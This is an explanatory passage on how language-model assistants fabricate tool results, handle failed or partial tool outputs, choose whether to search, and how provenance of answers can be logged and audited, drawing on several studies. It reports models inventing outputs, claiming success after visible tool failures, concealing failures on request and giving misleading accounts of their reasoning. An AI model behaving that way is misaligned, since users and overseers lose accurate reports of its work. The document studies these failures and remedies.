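Chatbots invented program output before most of them could run programs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from 2023 and 2024 on a free website that offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any tools. Many users assumed that the models could browse the web or run code, and the models sometimes responded as if they could. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The model wrote a program, then an "Output" section with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but they included 6 and 14, which weren't on the list.

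Another user, playing a chess-like game, asked the model to choose a move by calling a random function. The model replied that the function had returned 3. When the user later asked how it had made the call, the model said its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

O'Brien and colleagues found 84 conversations in which a user asked the model to run code or give the code's exact output. An automated search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit correction in only 35.7% of them. The rest weren't all fabrications, because a model can often correctly predict the output of a few simple lines of code.

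Models that do have tools can also invent results. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-analyzed 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. An earlier version had compared answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't give the temperature. The new version recomputed what most of the tools should have returned and checked the agents' calls and answers against that. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 tasks when a program looked for words from the reference text, but only 5.6% under the new check, because it had run no tool in 94% of the tasks.

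The share of traces with an invented result ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Traces | No tool ran | Invented a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 (8 billion parameters) | 200 | 126 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% |
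| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the rule that produced these figures missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

Of the traces in which no tool ran, 469 came from the nine commercial models. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, without waiting for the result. The surrounding software checked for a final answer first and, when it found one, ended the run and discarded the request. The answer therefore contained the model's prediction of the tool's output.

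Developers can prevent this by stopping the model as soon as it writes a tool request. They can also use an interface that keeps tool requests separate from ordinary text, as the major providers' APIs now do. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of traces with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with such an interface.

The tools were simulated and most of the models are now old, so the rates do not describe current products. But simulation alone probably doesn't explain the rates, because in a smaller test with different tasks, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

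Recent system cards suggest that newer models are less prone to this. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of these cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and then a fake result.

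In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed a developer's instructions to state something false when it judged the harm to be low.

OpenAI now monitors all external tool use by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior. A provider can compare the tool results with the answer, so it can notice an invented result much more easily than most users can.

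### Values reported after a tool fails

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested what a model does when it calls the right tool and gets nothing usable back. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records, such as a bank balance or a product's stock level, in 16 kinds of internal system. The model had to call a tool, and every call failed in one of eight ways. Because the records were fictional, the model could not have known the answers from training.

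The main results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was meant to provide. It answered 14.1% of them dishonestly. In nearly all these cases it stated a value that the tool's output didn't support, and in the few others it gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
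|---|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| Text cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | OK | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |

Some of these answers would not mislead anyone. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication even if it only repeats the unusable value, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" Repeating "[REDACTED]" would count too, which may be why that kind of failure has the highest rate. Plausible wrong answers, such as an invented balance of $4,182.30, matter most to users, but the overall rate does not separate them from the others.

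A short instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering lowered the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. An instruction to verify the tool's output, with no set way to report a failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues also found that the standard prompts in nine popular frameworks for building agents included no instructions for handling a tool failure.

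Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, also published in September, provide rates for more models. They wrote 100 tasks in which the model received a request and a record of a tool that had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. Human annotators then checked whether the model claimed a success it had no evidence for. The table shows how often it did so with ordinary instructions, with an added instruction to be open about failures, and with a form that had separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action:

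| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to disclose failures | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The rates in the first column are much higher than most users should expect, because many of the prompts put pressure on the model. For Sonnet 5, Nemotron and Terra, the errors were concentrated in two kinds of prompt, each making up a fifth of the tasks. These models falsely reported success 85% of the time when the prompt forced a choice between answers, and often when the user asked them to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero with neutral prompts, and even with urgent ones.

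In both studies, the tool failed every time, so a model that always reported failure would have done very well. Neither study can show whether the new instructions would make models reject results from tools that worked.

### Partial data

Instructions are less useful when the model doesn't notice the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, then made the tools fail in nine ways, such as denying access to a file or returning only some of its rows.

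Of 2,100 runs with a planned failure, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported value. The rate was 38.3% when the tool was set to return partial data. In one such run, the agent added up half the rows in a file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750. Telling the agent never to make up values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data stayed at about 40%.

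The agent with the $32,000 total added the rows it received and reported the sum, much as a model would with 21 months of Tarn Valley's sales. This is closer to a faithful report of a wrong input than to fabrication, as Kaynar and colleagues call it, so telling the agent to be honest is unlikely to fix it.

This also helps explain why cut-off text caused so few dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test. The text in that test ended before the requested value, so the model could detect that the value was missing. When asked for a sum, however, a model can compute one from half a table with no sign that the rest is missing.

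Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that combined a stronger AI model with programs that checked the answer's figures against the tools' output. The monitor cut the overall rate from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. A total computed from incomplete rows agrees with those rows, so the programs had no mismatch to find.

### Errors inside successful responses

The developer's own software can also miss a failure. Programs that communicate over the web usually check a status code, which is 200 when a request succeeds. If a web search fails while Claude is answering a question, Anthropic's API still returns 200 and puts the error in the response body.

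The status code is accurate in that the request for an answer succeeded. Claude may have written its answer after another search worked, or without any search results. A developer's program that checks only the status code will log the Tarn Valley request as a success and show the user an answer, even if the only search ended with the error `unavailable`.

To catch this, the program has to inspect the search result itself, which is a list if the search worked and a single error object if it failed. In Python, the check could look like this:

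```python
for block in response.content:
    if block.type == "web_search_tool_result":
        if not isinstance(block.content, list):
            print("Search failed:", block.content.error_code)
```

Other error codes mean that the query was too long or that the model had reached its search limit. Failed searches count toward that limit, so repeated failures can use up the model's searches. If the model searches from inside a program and exceeds the limit, the program ends with an error, and the developer has to look for that error in the code execution results.

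### One wrong input

Gurram measured the effect of a wrong input by changing one value in an agent's first tool call, after the model had written the call but before the tool ran. London might become Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The new value was always one the tool could accept. Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the change, giving 1,085 pairs of runs.

The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones. Another 47 answers went from wrong to right, probably because of ordinary variation between runs. The error rate was high even before the change, partly because the prompt did not tell the models what inputs each tool took. Among the 376 pairs where the changed run called at least one tool and made only valid calls, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

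The agents could have recovered by noticing that the weather report was for Manchester and asking again for London, but in 157 of the 286 cases the agent never repeated the call with the right value. This suggests that models often fail to catch a wrong input afterward, though the experiment doesn't show how often they choose one themselves.

People who see only the final answer may not catch the error either. Three AI judges, given the answer and a description of the task, put the increase in errors at just 2.5 percentage points. A weather report for the wrong city still looks like a good one. Software could detect the problem by comparing the city in the question with the city in the tool call, as long as the trace records the input the tool actually received.

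Tests of this kind can also make a bad agent look good. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly called any tools, so there was almost nothing to alter, and its error rate barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%. An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that it had rejected 95% of the altered inputs.

### Training or software

Gurram's traces are strong evidence that the software was at fault, because it discarded tool requests that the models had written. Sethi and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, and the added status line removed nearly all the dishonest answers that remained. If training had made models invent answers whenever data was missing, such a small change should not have worked so well.

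But models behave differently in the same situation, and the software can't be the reason. When Gurram's software ran no tool, GPT-4o mini invented a result in 29 of 120 traces, by an AI judge's count, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 28 of 30. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer about equally often (in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs), but DeepSeek reported wrong or unsupported values in 5.5% of runs, compared with 19.0% for Haiku. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 also suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing the model.

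Training is the most likely source of these differences, although none of the studies varied it directly. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made answers more convincing without making them more correct. A rater who doesn't run the code may well prefer neat, invented output to an admission that the model can't run it.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of failure matters more than the model, because it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication (6.1% compared with 3.8%). Both figures are small, so neither factor explains much about whether a particular run will go wrong. Even with an explicit error message, agents gave wrong or unsupported values in 15.3% of runs in which they were denied access to a file, perhaps because these tasks had several steps and offered other sources of data.

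The software often makes it possible for a model to invent a result, and training affects how often the model does so. Most developers can change only the software. Sethi and colleagues suggest that it convert silent failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. For Tarn Valley, the database tool could count the rows and return "error: 21 of 24 months available" instead of a table that looks complete.

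## When the system decides which tools to use

A database tool that reports which months of data are missing helps only if the model calls it. In most systems the model decides whether to call a tool, and readers often can't tell whether it called one or even had one.

### Who controls the choice

Developers control the choice through a setting called `tool_choice`, which they send to the API with each request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar options under different names:

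| What the model may do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for itself whether to call a tool (the default) | `auto` | `auto` |
| Call at least one tool, but choose which | `required` | `any` |
| Call one particular tool | A named function | `tool` |
| Call no tools | `none` | `none` |

Requiring a model to use "a tool" does not guarantee that it will search. If it has both a calculator and a search tool, it can meet the requirement by calling the calculator.

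According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and four other recent models return an error if a developer tries to require a tool. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accept the requirement but skip their usual reasoning before the call. Developers using Anthropic's strongest public model therefore can't require a tool, though they can still forbid tools.

Developers can also influence tool use through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model before the user's question. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* suggests "Always call a tool first before responding" as a way to strongly encourage tool use. In a sample prompt in its Claude Cookbook, however, Anthropic tells Claude to search only when it can't answer confidently, because Claude can be "over-eager to call tools". Users rarely see these instructions, so the same model might search for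 Tarn Valley's revenue in one app and answer from memory in another for no visible reason.

The list of tools can also change during a run. OpenAI recommends that developers start with fewer than 20 functions, and its newer models can search for and load others when needed. An application may therefore have a tool for company accounts that the model never loaded.

People who use a finished app have only the controls its developer provides, because they don't send the API requests themselves. They can still ask for a search in a message. The product may also choose the model. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes a router in ChatGPT that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly according to whether the conversation needed tools. Models differ in how readily they search, so a change of model can affect whether a search happens.

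### When Claude searches

According to Anthropic's published account, Claude uses its web search tool for recent events, current prices and statistics, and details of organizations, people or products that might have changed, and whenever the user asks it to look something up. It answers without searching when the question is about established facts, mathematics or coding concepts, when the task is creative writing, and when the material is already in the conversation.

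These rules clearly call for a search when the question is about Tarn Valley's growth last year. A question about its growth in 2019 is harder to classify, because it concerns a specific company but its answer is unlikely to change. Anthropic's account sorts questions mainly by whether their answers change, but a model also needs to search if it never learned the answer, which may be the case for a small pump maker's 2019 results.

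*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; results updated August 2026) tested models on both kinds of question. One set had 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The other had 288 questions about facts that had changed since then, such as who now holds a particular office. The models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt did not encourage them to search.

| Model | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, search available | Changed facts, searched | Changed facts, correct |
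|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 66.2% |

Search helped these models a great deal with fixed facts, so a rule of searching only for facts that change would have lowered their scores by 14 to 33 percentage points.

When asked about facts that had changed, the models searched about nine times in ten, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. But skipped searches explain only about a fifth of Sonnet's wrong answers and two-fifths of GPT-5-mini's. The rest came after a search. One model, asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, correctly decided to search but left the year out of its query, "OKF CEO", and named a later chief executive.

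The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. When search was available, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the fixed facts grew from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku.

### Four possible outcomes

A decision about a tool can turn out in four ways:

| | The model calls the tool | The model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool needed** | It searches for Tarn Valley's 2025 results | It gives the 2024 growth rate from memory |
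| **Tool not needed** | It searches for the meaning of "revenue" | It explains "revenue" from memory |

Researchers call the top-right outcome underuse and the bottom-left one overuse. To count them, they first have to define when a tool is needed. That depends on the model, since one model may easily do a multiplication that another gets wrong.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had each model try every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted the tool as needed. They then gave the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. These are the results for two of their four models:

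| Model and task | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 12.0% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 57.2% |

Qwen used the calculator too much and the search tool too little, so a general instruction to use tools more, or to use them less, would not fix both problems. By this measure, the four models made the wrong decision in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases.

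The measure is strict, because a tool counts as needed even if the model solves the problem without it nine times out of ten. A model that skips the tool in such a case will still usually be right. The four models also have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages don't describe the leading chatbots.

### Overuse and underuse in larger models

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, included a much stronger model, GPT-5.5. In one task, the models described 500 entities that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI judge scored the descriptions for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The search tool returned up to five snippets. The table compares four policies, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

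| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and scored no better than it did without searching. The best possible policy would have searched only slightly more often, so the problem was mainly that GPT-5.5 chose the wrong entities to search for. Mistral never searched and scored 13 points lower than it would have by always searching.

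No real system could match the last column, because that policy has both answers before it picks one. The policy also benefits from luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and the better of any two would tend to score higher than a single answer, even if search made no difference.

Some other leading models also make tool calls that have little to do with how hard the problem is. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) split a set of school-level math problems into easy and hard ones for each model, according to how often the model solved them without tools. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 tool calls per easy problem and 0.88 per hard one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made more calls on the easy problems (0.44) than on the hard ones (0.33). GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer to the expected pattern, making more calls on the hard problems. GPT-5.2 went from 0.10 calls per easy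 problem to 0.20 per hard one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.98 to 1.26.

Zeng and colleagues also report that most models did worse on the easy problems when they had tools, which fits the earlier evidence that unneeded tools can lower accuracy. But their method exaggerates the effect. They classed problems as easy because the model had done well on them, and some of that success was luck, so scores would have dropped on a second attempt even without tools.

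One likely cause of overuse is training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer, because unnecessary calls don't reduce the reward. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use grew during this kind of training. When they changed the reward to favor fewer calls, tool use fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. Whether the same change would work as well in the largest commercial models is unknown.

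### The gap between internal signals and calls

Instructions are an imprecise way to correct overuse of tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard tasks. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 points on hard ones, because the models also dropped calls they needed.

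The models' internal numbers were a better guide to when a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers, just before the model began its answer, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the probe's prediction to choose the opening words of the answer, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy.

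Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap. In most of the mistaken decisions they traced, the probe's reading was right but the model acted against it. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's mistaken decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

Both research groups say the model knows when it needs a tool but doesn't act on that knowledge, which may overstate what the model knows. Long numbers make multiplication hard, so a probe could predict failure from their length alone, even if the model had no estimate of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues note that the difficulty of arithmetic problems is visible in this way, and their probes did worse on factual questions, where it mostly isn't. Either way, at least among open models of this size, the model contains information about when it needs a tool but uses it poorly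 when deciding whether to call one.

Using a probe requires access to a model's internal numbers, which only the provider has for a closed model. Asking the model is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues found that models' answers about whether they needed help often didn't match their behavior, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after indicating that it didn't need to.

### Why search can look harmful when it helps

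When a model decides whether to search, the questions it searches for are usually harder than the ones it answers from memory. Comparing the accuracy of the two groups in a log can therefore make search look less helpful than it is.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It answers 600 easy ones from memory and searches for 400 hard ones:

| Questions | Number | Correct as answered | Correct without search |
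|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered from memory | 600 | 95% | 95% |
| Hard, answered with search | 400 | 80% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 89% | 73% |

A log would contain only the third column, in which answers with search were right 80% of the time and answers without it 95% of the time. A manager who saw this might switch search off to improve accuracy, but overall accuracy would fall from 89% to 73%.

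The misleading 15-point gap combines two effects:

$$\underbrace{80 - 95}_{\text{gap in the log}} = \underbrace{(80 - 40)}_{\text{effect of search}} + \underbrace{(40 - 95)}_{\text{harder questions}} = 40 - 55 = -15$$

Search raised accuracy on the hard questions by 40 points, but those questions started out 55 points behind.

The same thing happened in Kale's test of fixed facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions and got 74% of them right. When Kale asked the same 681 questions with search turned off, Haiku got only 36% right. Search corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. But Haiku got 79% right on the 102 questions it chose to answer without searching, so comparing the two groups from the log alone would make search look slightly harmful.

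Kale nevertheless takes the higher accuracy on questions answered without a search as a sign that unnecessary searching can hurt. The 33 spoiled answers suggest that it can, but the comparison between searched and unsearched questions is not evidence for it. Accuracy was also lower after two searches than after one, but that doesn't show the second search did damage, because models tend to search again when the first attempt has failed.

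A system's log will instead make search look better than it is if the system uses search mostly for simple questions, such as today's weather, and answers difficult ones from memory.

### When the tool drops out silently

A model may also answer from memory because the tool isn't working. The *File Search* guide from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, describes a system in which the model decides whether to search the user's documents. If the search service is unavailable, the system answers without the documents and shows no error, which the guide calls "graceful degradation".

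Suppose someone uploads Tarn Valley's annual report and asks about revenue growth while the file retrieval service is down. The model answers 12% from memory. The request succeeds and the answer reads normally, but it has no citations.

A careful user might notice the missing citations, but they have several possible explanations in this system:

- The model chose not to search.
- It searched and found nothing.
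- The search service was down.
- An administrator had turned document search off, in which case the system ignores the tool.
- The model read the whole document, which produces no citations and no record of a search.

In the last case, an answer that may draw on every page of the report looks the same as one that draws on none. A developer can tell some of these cases apart because a search normally adds an entry to the response. But reading a whole document adds no entry, and neither does a disabled tool. The guide's list of status events includes an event for completed searches but not for failed ones.

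Letting the request continue makes sense when the user asked for something like a shorter version of an email, because the failed document search doesn't matter and an error message would get in the way. Hiding the failure is harmful when the question depended on the document. Anthropic's web search also lets the model continue, but it reports the error to the developer.

### The auditability gap

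The auditability gap is the difference between what happened in a run and what a user or auditor can establish about it. When the system chooses its own tools, five questions show how wide the gap is:

| Question | What would answer it | Why the answer may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Was search available? | The tools and settings in the request | Users don't see them, and a server may ignore a tool that the request lists |
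| Did the model try it? | A tool call in the trace | The app may not show it, and some kinds of reading leave no entry |
| Did it fail? | An error in the tool's result | The system may fall back to memory without reporting one |
| Why did the model skip it? | The setting and system prompt, in part | No entry records the cause |
| Would the answer have differed? | Another run with the opposite choice | One trace shows only one choice |

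A good log can show whether search was available, whether the model tried it and whether it failed. It is harder to establish why no search happened. If the developer set `tool_choice` to `none`, the model couldn't search. With `auto`, the cause lies in the model's computation. The provider may hide the model's written reasoning, and if a user asks afterward why it didn't search, the model generates a plausible explanation as it would any other text, so the explanation may not be the real reason.

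A reader cannot tell from the log of a single run whether a search would have changed the answer. Even if a search ran, filtering may have kept its results from the model.

### The case for letting the model choose

Automatic selection is the default because the alternatives are expensive or inconvenient. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so a service that ran one search for each of a million questions would pay $10,000. If it searched at GPT-5.5's rate, for 32% of questions, it would pay $3,200. The developer also pays for the text each search returns, and pays for it again on each later turn of the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a one-line question about Claude Shannon's birth used 6,039 input tokens.

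Searching also takes time. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically needs one to three searches and that a comparison can need ten or more. Users shouldn't have to wait for searches when their request doesn't need them, such as when they ask for a birthday poem.

Users would also make poor choices about which tools to use. Someone who asks about revenue "last year" may not know the model's knowledge cutoff or realize that it matters. A model that runs a search for nine in ten questions about facts that have changed probably does better than most people would if they had to turn search on themselves.

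Automatic selection reduces accuracy more for some models than for others. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 less accurate when it didn't search every time, while Mistral was 0.13 less accurate. A developer can't assume that a policy that suits one model will suit its replacement.

### Requiring, showing and logging

Requiring a search is the most direct remedy when an answer has to be current. It guarantees that the model will attempt a search, but not that the query will be good or that the answer will depend on the results. It also wastes money on questions that don't need a search, and several of the newest Claude models don't allow the requirement.

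A developer can get around that restriction by running the search in ordinary software and giving the model the results along with the question. Kale tried this with Google, using the titles and snippets of the top two results. On the changed facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.9%, and the other three models gained between 19 and 25 points. Most of GPT-5's gain must have come from something other than the guaranteed search, since it had answered only 8% of the questions without searching. The search engine and the way the system wrote its queries also differed.

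Showing the tool's status takes far fewer resources. An app could display "Answered without searching" or "Document search failed; this answer doesn't use your file". Either message would have warned the person who got 12% for Tarn Valley. The software that runs the tools should produce the message, because a model's output can describe a search that never happened. A status line doesn't make the answer more accurate, though, and it helps only people who read it.

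Logging how the system chose its tools helps anyone who audits its answers later. For each answer, the developer would save the available tools, the `tool_choice` setting, the system prompt, every call and error, and any fallback to memory. The log doesn't help the user at the time, and it can't explain a choice if the system never recorded the reason. But the developer could use it to find every answer the system gave while document search was down.

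For a financial app, the developer could require a search or a file lookup for questions about company results, let the model decide for other questions, and show the status in both cases. To check whether the model chooses well, the developer would also have to run some questions both with and without the tools. The software should pick those questions at random, because testing only questions the model chose to search for would leave out the searches it skipped.

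## How provenance can be recorded and tested

A log of the tools that a system chose and ran only lists events. To explain why a model answered 15% for Tarn Valley, an auditor has to connect those events by establishing which search returned which passage, whether the model received that passage, and whether the passage justifies the number.

### A graph of the run

Wang and colleagues propose recording these connections as a graph, a set of points with labeled arrows between them. Some points hold content, such as a question, a passage or an answer, and others are events, such as a search or a step in which the model writes text. A tool call and its result are therefore separate points, even though a simple log may put them in one entry.

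Suppose a search returns both the line "Total revenue 200 230" from the annual report and the October headline "Tarn Valley revenue up 18%", and the model correctly answers 15%. These are the main arrows in the graph:

| Connection | Relation | How an auditor could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The search produced the revenue line and the headline | Generate | Read the log |
| The software gave both to the model when it wrote the answer | Use | Read the log |
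| The model would have written something else without the revenue line | Depend-on | Run the step again without the line |
| The model computed 15% from the figures in the line | Derive | Compare the line with the answer |
| The line justifies the claim that revenue grew by 15% | Support | Read the line and the claim |

"Use" means only that the model received the text, so it applies to the headline as well. The framework has four more relations: trigger, contradict, invalidate and update. The user's question triggered the search. If Tarn Valley later corrects its 2025 revenue to $224 million, the corrected report contradicts the old line and invalidates the claim of 15%. If the app then changes its answer to 12%, it has updated the answer.

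An auditor who only wants to know whether a claim is justified can reduce the graph to evidence and claims. This version keeps the arrows for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation, and drops those for execution and influence. It also adds "candidate" arrows where a source could have contributed to a claim but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim. The October headline would get a candidate arrow because the model had it while writing. In the survey's example, the reduction keeps 7 of 20 arrows and adds 4 candidates.

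The reduced graph can't replace the full one, because very different runs can produce the same reduced graph. A model that found the revenue line in one search would look the same as one that needed ten. A record of what ran and what influenced the answer also can't replace the evidence, because an answer of 18% could depend on the headline even if the headline doesn't support it.

Few existing systems record this much. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results to the final answer and any later correction. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. Such a benchmark would be hard to score because careful annotators can disagree about whether an unnecessary passage counts as a dependency.

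### Who produced the record

Each arrow in the graph can come from the software that ran the tools, from the model, or from someone who examined the run afterward.

Software logs are the best evidence of what ran and what came back, and they are easy to collect because the software already handles every call. But even the most detailed log can't establish whether a source supports a claim or whether the answer depended on that source. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who need auditable systems to log each step and put their remaining resources into the ability to rerun steps and clear rules for judging support. Logging every token would use more resources without providing either.

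A model can record its own sources by writing citations. A citation links a sentence to an exact passage, which an event log doesn't do. But it is the weakest kind of record, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. The model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, because it is also text the model generated rather than an observation of how it reached the answer.

An auditor can establish support and dependence only if someone saved the evidence. Auditing also takes time, and two auditors may disagree about whether a passage is sufficient. The three kinds of record work best together: the auditor uses the citation to find the passage, checks the log to confirm that the model received it, and decides whether it supports the claim.

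### Whether the passage reproduces the answer

One way to check a model's account of its sources is to give the model only the passage it named and ask the question again. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) calls a passage verifiable provenance if the same model then gives an equivalent answer. The researchers work with journalists extracting the names of officers who used force from more than 3,500 police case files. One file is 35 pages long, so a reliable pointer to the right sentences would save a lot of reading.

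Lin and colleagues showed models a question, its answer and the numbered sentences of an accompanying document, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. They used five sets of 500 questions. The chosen sentences failed to reproduce the answer 35% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 26% for GPT-4o and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. Only the Gemini figure is close to the "roughly half" that Lin and colleagues give as a summary. These rates may not apply to a current model that cites sources as it writes, because all three models are old and picked the sentences after the answer was written.

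Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question was no more dependable. Even selections containing a tenth of the document reproduced the answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the question set.

The alternative is to search for a passage that passes the test. The simplest method deletes one sentence at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. On research papers averaging 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer. Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, first narrows the document to the most relevant blocks. It then deletes sentences in batches of one, two, four and so on, going back to one whenever the answer changes. This costs about as much as the original question. By design, BLIP returns only passages that reproduce the answer.

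A passage can pass this test and still be poor evidence. If a model wrongly gives 25% for Tarn Valley's growth, the line "Pumps 120 150" will probably lead it to 25% again. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The answer is 3, and a passage containing only the number 3 reproduces it, but a reader couldn't use that passage to check the calculation.

The model may also reproduce the answer from memory. The definition doesn't rule this out, so an auditor should ask the question without the passage too. If the model still answers 15%, getting the same answer with the passage is weak evidence that the model used it.

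### Making each sentence cite a tool result

Developers can also train a model to produce better records. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images using seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, the model records the tool call that supports it, the relevant part of the result, and how the sentence relates to that part. The relation can be quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. For "Revenue grew by 15%", such a record might list the first file search, the line "Total revenue 200 230" and "inference", because the model had to calculate the percentage.

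Software checks that the record has the right format. An AI judge then checks that the tool call exists, that its result contains the cited evidence, and that the evidence supports the sentence. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward is

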